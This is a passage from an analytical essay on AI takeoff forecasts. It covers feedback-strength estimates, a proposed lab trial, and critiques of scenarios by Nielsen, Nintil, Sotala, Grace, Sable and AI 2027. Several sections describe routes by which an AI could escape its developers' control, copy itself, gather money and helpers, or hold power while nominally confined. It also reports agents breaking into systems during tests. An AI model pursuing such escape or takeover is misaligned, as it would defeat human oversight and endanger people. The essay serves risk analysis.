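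Anthropic's August estimate compared research with AI to research without it. METR's October assessment compared Anthropic's progress with its progress a year earlier, when its engineers already had coding agents. So AI could make research less than twice as fast as without AI, as Anthropic believed in August, even though the company was progressing about twice as fast as a year before. Additional staff and computing power would account for the rest.

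### The calculation behind "not currently strong enough"

For progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, the feedback through software needs a strength above 1, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures put it at about 0.6. They get this by multiplying three numbers:

strength of the feedback = *r* × *u* × *s*

Here *r* is the returns to research, *u* is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *s* is the number of points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

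Efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so *r* is 1. The estimate for *s* is 6.5, the rate at which scores have risen with the computing power used for training. This assumes that better software has the same effect as more computing power. So *u* has to exceed 1/6.5, the 15% threshold mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

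There was almost no direct evidence about *u*, so the estimate comes from comparing two models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain, *u* is ln(4)/16, which is about 0.087, or 9% per point. The strength of the feedback is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

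Other plausible inputs give very different results:

| Assumption changed | Strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, which is a third of research | 0.19 |
| The fourfold gain came entirely from the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate. They also point out that a gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by less, because labour is only part of what research requires. Both corrections would weaken the feedback.

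But the 9% is an average over more than a year. If the early models hardly helped and the later ones helped a great deal, the recent value of *u* could already be above 15%. The last row uses the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth, which makes *r* about 2.1. The conclusion would reverse if efficiency grew more than about sevenfold a year, with the other inputs unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues' figure for research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how much of research spending the agents account for. If the agents' share was already substantial, research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, and *r* is lower unless software is also improving faster.

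The available figures therefore neither show a self-sustaining acceleration nor rule one out. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

### The most useful measurement

According to the same note, the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress, which *u* is meant to capture. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which a laboratory could give some of its research teams a new model and the others an older one, give every team the same computing power, and compare how much each group improves the software.

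The size of the gap between the models matters. If they are one point apart, the laboratory has to tell a 15% gain from a 9% gain, which would be very hard because research teams' results vary widely. If they are eight points apart, the same values of *u* would make research about 3.1 or 2.0 times as fast. A laboratory may be unwilling to keep its best model from half its teams for long, but it could give teams access in random order over a couple of months and compare those with the model to those still waiting.

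Only the laboratories can run this trial, because nobody else has the unreleased models, the teams and enough computing power, but outsiders could check it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. The evaluators would also need to be free to publish the result, which can't be taken for granted, since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment.

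Without running a trial, the laboratories could publish how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024, which would help settle whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year. They could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. But to find out whether *u* is rising, they would have to repeat the trial with each major new model.

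## Building and checking a takeoff scenario

An estimate of *r*, or of how long a chip plant takes to build, covers one part of a takeoff. A scenario puts the parts together in a story about who builds what, what happens next and how long it takes. Critics can attack a concrete scenario step by step, and they will usually find a weak step. But nobody can check a vague one, because it depends on the AI being clever enough to overcome obstacles that the writer hasn't described.

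### Answering objections one at a time

One way to deal with the dilemma is to start with a simple story and repair it whenever someone objects. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) does this to find out why well-informed people disagree about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He assumes that ASI exists and imagines someone who wants to kill a great many people asking it for a weapon.

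A sceptic may object that developers will train the system to refuse. Nielsen replies that armies and others will want versions without such limits, and that the limits are cheap to remove. If the sceptic doubts that anyone wants to end the world, Nielsen points to groups that have tried. He thinks the best objection is that governments and other institutions will meet smaller dangers first and learn to deal with them, as they did when chemicals damaged the ozone layer. He answers that this works only if ASI's capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

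Most of these objections raise questions people can investigate, such as what it costs to remove an AI's safeguards. The exception is the objection that an AI adds nothing to what a search engine offers. Nielsen replies with evidence that today's models are getting better at combining sources, but he also assumes that ASI would be far better still. That assumption is legitimate in a story about conduct, and he says he doesn't intend the scenario to convince anyone. But his reply about institutions depends on the speed of takeoff, which he doesn't estimate.

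Nielsen thinks people disagree because they need different amounts of evidence to be convinced and trust simplified "toy" models to different degrees. Early in the twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the climate because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models only began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks arguments about ASI are still at the toy stage, and may be harder to improve because an ASI could do something decisive that nobody predicted.

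### Leaving out the extreme abilities

Giving the AI fewer abilities can also strengthen a scenario. The blogger Nintil, in *Set Sail For Fail?*, noticed that writers on AI risk often explain an AI's victory by advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or an ability to persuade anyone of anything. Many readers find these implausible and dismiss the whole argument. Nintil therefore assumes that the AI has none of them, only fast reactions, an excellent memory and better planning than people can manage.

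To show that this might be enough, Nintil imagines that everyone at Google could share thoughts directly, remember everything and think a hundred times faster. Nintil thinks such an organisation could threaten humanity, given enough time. It could earn money, set up companies and hire people who didn't know whom they worked for. But without nanotechnology it would need either human helpers or many robots, and Nintil doubts that anyone can design great robots without trial and error. The scenario is easier to check without the extreme abilities, because the AI has to get its resources from somewhere.

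Nintil also criticises the idea that an AI will always find a way, which is another form of the "smart enough" answer. People often defend this idea by saying that someone in the tenth century could not have imagined air conditioning. Nintil replies that this person didn't know the relevant physics, whereas we know roughly what the laws of nature allow. Surprises are more likely in software, where attackers have found astonishing faults, and less likely in society, which is too noisy for long chains of cause and effect. Nintil is very sceptical of one writer's example, in which an AI starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy.

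Nintil's scenario still starts from an AI that can do any cognitive task that any living person can do, a hundred times faster, which makes it at least a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Nintil also assumes that somebody builds this AI, that safety research fails and that the AI's goal is hostile. The essay therefore supports a claim about what such an AI could do, and Nintil says explicitly that the essay isn't about how likely AGI is or when it will come.

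### Steps and routes

Critics often say that AI scenarios are conjunctive, meaning that many things must all happen. Defenders reply, as Yudkowsky did to Kruel, that the case is disjunctive, so any one of several things would be enough.

A scenario can be improbable even if each of its steps is likely. If it has five required steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Several improbable routes to the same result can together make it fairly likely. If there are three independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%.

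A critic can easily lower a scenario's total probability by dividing it into more steps. If the critic splits each of the five steps in two and still gives each part 80%, the total drops from 33% to 11%, even though nothing about the world has changed. If a step has an 80% chance, its two halves should have about 89% each.

Kruel argued on LessWrong that the case for an intelligence explosion is conjunctive, meaning that it depends on a set of assumptions that must all be true. He thought it seems disjunctive only while it is described vaguely. For instance, a simple algorithm for general intelligence has to exist, people have to find it, and extra computing power has to be enough for that algorithm to discover better ones. He compared this last assumption to expecting a Babylonian mathematician copied into a supercomputer to discover modern physics.

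Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, defends the opposite view. He describes four ways in which an AI could gain a decisive advantage over people:

- Computers may already be very powerful when someone discovers how to run a general AI on them, so that thousands or millions of AIs can start at once.
- AIs may design faster hardware for themselves, and so design the next hardware sooner.
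- AIs may design more intelligent AIs, which do the same.
- People may gradually hand over more and more of the economy because AIs are cheaper and better workers.

These routes can reinforce one another, as Sotala points out, so they aren't independent. His list also begins with "Suppose that we built a general AI", so all four fail if nobody builds one.

If several routes depend on the same assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds can be much lower. Suppose again that there are three routes, each with a 20% chance, but that all three need general AI. There is a 25% chance that somebody builds general AI, and if they do, each route has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, since 80% of 25% is 20%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now about 25% instead of 49%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 25%.

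Most scenarios combine steps and routes. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) lists alternative routes under several headings, including how an AI becomes capable and how it becomes free to act. For example, an AI might escape, or its owners might release it to keep up with competitors. It might also remain officially confined but be in control because its advice had always been right and no one dared to ignore it. A scenario needs at least one route under every heading. If there are three headings with three routes each, and every route independently has a 20% chance of working, then each heading has a 49% chance of having a working route, and the chance that all three do is about 12%.

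Kruel was right that, at some level, a precise scenario depends on several things all being true, and Sotala is right that one blocked route needn't make the outcome impossible. Sotala's alternative routes help most where there is already evidence for them. For example, companies now give AI agents access to many of their systems, so a scenario no longer needs Kruel's secret conspiracy. But every alternative still assumes that someone builds the AI.

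### Danger below superintelligence

Sotala also argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, if it had a few crucial capabilities such as breaking into computers. He uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a position from which an AI could kill ten million people or more, and distinguishes it from the decisive advantage needed for world domination. An AI might act even with a poor chance of success if it expected a rival AI to act first otherwise.

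In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests that went wrong. These incidents show that AI can do harm without being superintelligent, but not that a takeoff is coming or that similar agents could cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that research on badly specified goals can show that a particular kind of failure happens, but not how probable extinction is.

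### Gaps about capability

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts lists gaps in the usual argument for existential risk and describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered. Each objection is therefore a small scenario. Several concern the step from "more capable than a person" to "able to overpower humanity".

People are powerful mostly because they share knowledge and work together, not because of their individual intelligence. Grace notes that a genius in the Stone Age may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help, so we shouldn't expect one AI that is somewhat more intelligent than a person to invent a better weapon.

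The obvious reply is that the AI could be copied, since 100,000 AIs might do what one can't. But then the scenario has to specify how many copies there are and whose processors they run on. Grace herself says that the AIs probably can't take over the world if together they are only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably can if they equal a million human civilisations. OpenAI's agents, which did about three days of work for every day of human work in August 2026, are much closer to the first case.

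Grace also notes that an AI's opponents will have tools. An AI that made art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators. Similarly, a company defending its network in 2027 will have AI to help. This reduces the attacking AI's advantage, unless it is much better than any AI the defenders trust.

Finally, if AIs sell their work through the economy, their owners receive the money, so the AIs can't necessarily spend it on their own plans. Grace concludes that existential risk is a reasonable concern but doesn't see why anyone should think it overwhelmingly likely. Her list is most useful as a guide to what a scenario should specify: how many copies there are, what they work on, who controls what they earn, and how well equipped their opponents are.

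### Sable and *AI 2027*

Two well-known scenarios from 2025 handle the dilemma differently. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to work on unsolved math problems, and Sable uses some of this time to plan how to escape the company's control. It later copies itself elsewhere, obtains money and human helpers, and becomes far more intelligent, and in the end everyone dies.

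Sable isn't a superintelligence at first, and it gets its first processors from its makers, so the story avoids the resource circle. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a forecast. They are confident about the ending but not the route, so if a critic showed that one of Sable's steps was impossible, they could reply that a real AI would do something else. The story also gives no dates or probabilities to check. It can make their argument easier to imagine, but the evidence for that argument has to come from the rest of the book.

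*AI 2027* is a month-by-month account of how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, and humanity survives in only one of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, together with forecasts, data and the code for their simulations. They presented 2027 as a plausible date, though it was not the median estimate of any of them.

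Kokotajlo's record is part of the case for taking *AI 2027* seriously. In 2021 he wrote a similar account of the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. People did almost all AI research in those years, so even a perfect forecast of that period would show little about how fast research goes when AI does it.

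Some writers publish several scenarios instead of one. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five, ranging from a plateau in AI's capabilities to a rapid takeoff driven by self-improvement. Readers can then see which assumptions lead to which future, but a takeoff in one of five scenarios doesn't mean that its probability is 20%.

### The argument over the timelines model

The methods behind *AI 2027* are published, so critics could examine it in a way that nobody can examine Sable. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal, whose chess experiments came up earlier, studied the code that forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder". Such an AI could do an AI researcher's job at thirty times the speed of a person and a thirtieth of the cost.

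The simpler of two methods extends METR's time horizons, at an 80% success rate, until they reach a threshold. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of work and his co-author Nikola at six weeks. Each of them gave about 40% of the probability to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, *n* doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

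This never reaches 45 months, however large *n* is. On this curve, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever the curve starts. The table uses a working year of 2,000 hours and omits the extra acceleration that the model adds for AI's help with research.

| Horizon at the start | Threshold | Doublings | Months if doublings get 10% shorter | Months if they stay the same |
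|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 37 | 73 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 6 weeks | 46 | 45 | 206 |

The real starting point was 15 minutes. Starting the curve at 15 nanoseconds, as if AI had been sixty billion times worse, would have delayed the superhuman coder by less than a year and a half. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

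titotal accepts that a curve with this flaw might still be a good approximation for a short time, but found little reason to choose it. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's eleven data points equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. The original model also allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although the result depends heavily on it.

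The presentation had problems too. A widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was not representative. For the second and preferred method, the write-up fits a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulations use dates that the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed their choices. titotal first called this part of the write-up a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table did list the dates.

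Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared, accepted some of it and changed the model. To the more general complaint, he replied that a flawed model is still worth publishing, because others can see where the forecast comes from and can criticise and improve the model. Someone who has to make plans needs some estimate, and titotal's objections don't supply a better date. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* also argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

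Lifland's reply is a good reason to publish the model, but not to put much trust in its dates. The dispute over the curve is whether doublings get shorter, and a model that assumes they do can't be evidence that they do. Still, titotal could find this assumption within weeks only because the code was public.

### Grading the forecast

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had predicted for 2025. They averaged the results by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want it to dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. A separate update in July 2026 put the pace at about 75%.

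Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the scenario's dates for the slower pace. Its takeoff year, 2027, began 21 months after publication and ended after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

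Many of the descriptions in *AI 2027* held up well. Coding agents became popular, and agents that run errands on the web struggled to find users. But the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the actual lead among the top American companies was closer to zero to two months. AI also helped a great deal with coding but less with other parts of research.

The grade, like rising benchmark scores, is better evidence about AI's general progress than about a takeoff. Suppose the observed results had a 60% chance if a takeoff was coming and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Someone who had thought a takeoff 50% likely should then raise that estimate to about 55%. How much AI speeds up research is more relevant. The AI Futures Project says its estimate of that speedup for early 2025 was too high and that it wishes it had better data.

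Stretching the calendar can also make the scenario harder to test. If reality had moved at 20% of the predicted pace, the same method would only have postponed the takeoff to the 2030s. The method does allow for events taking a different direction, but naming a pace at which the scenario would be abandoned would make it more testable.

A reader commenting on the grading pointed to an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra as an example of how much one number can matter. The forecast came close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, and 200% to a 243-fold gain.

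### An audit of *AI 2027*

The table divides the scenario into six stages, lists the dates that *AI 2027* gives or implies, and compares each stage with the evidence available in late 2026.

| Stage and date | Capability needed | Resources and time needed | Evidence so far | Does it hold without the later stages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Useful but unreliable agents, 2025 | Short tasks in coding and online research | Existing data centres and paying customers | This happened, mostly as described | Yes |
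| 2. AI that speeds up AI research, late 2025 to 2026 | Writing code and running experiments under direction | Fast-growing computing power, paid for by investors | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August, but the size of the speedup is uncertain | Yes |
| 3. Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Programming projects that last weeks or years | Processors for many copies, and four to ten more doublings of the time horizon | Horizons of at least 16 hours, at a 50% success rate | Yes, but the date depends on the chosen curve |
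| 4. AI that does all AI research, later in 2027 | Choosing projects, judging results and abandoning bad ideas | Processors for experiments, and a few months | No AI at this level in Anthropic's index, and reviewers rejected both papers by AI agents | Yes, if coding agents and people can develop the missing judgement |
| 5. Superintelligence, end of 2027 | Better than people at nearly all cognitive work | Large software gains within months, on a limited stock of processors | Estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, and the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself | Yes in form, but it needs acceleration that nobody has shown |
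| 6. An automated economy, one or two years later | Designing and running factories, robots and mines | Materials, electricity and construction | A chip plant takes years to build | Only if existing factories and robots can build the first new ones |

The first two stages have largely happened. For the third, a horizon of 16 hours is four doublings short of Nikola's threshold and about ten short of Lifland's. If each doubling takes four months, Nikola's threshold is sixteen months away and Lifland's almost three and a half years. The true distances are longer, because both thresholds are for an 80% success rate and the 16-hour horizon is for 50%. A superhuman coder in March 2027 therefore looks very unlikely unless the doublings become much faster, but one by 2030 wouldn't require anything unusual.

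The gap between the third and fourth stages is harder to measure. *AI 2027* allows about nine months from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, enough for three consecutive three-month training runs. Faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of research, so AI also has to learn to choose good projects. Training a system to do this is hard when the results take months to arrive and experts disagree about them.

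None of the first five stages assumes that a superintelligence already exists in order to explain how one arises. In the timelines model, AI doesn't even increase the supply of computing power. So *AI 2027* isn't circular, and critics have to argue that particular steps are improbable or too fast. The sixth stage avoids circular reasoning about resources only if its defenders can say what the first robots build, with which materials, and how long it takes.

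A reader can turn the audit into a probability and revise it as events unfold. Suppose that in 2025 she gave each of the first two stages a 90% chance, the third 80%, the fourth 60% and the fifth 40%, each given the ones before it and without a deadline. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance of superintelligence by this path. Now that the first two stages have largely happened, the chance is about 19%. A superhuman coder would raise it to 24%, and AI that did all AI research would raise it to 40%. These numbers are invented, but with any similar set, success at the early stages changes the total only a little.
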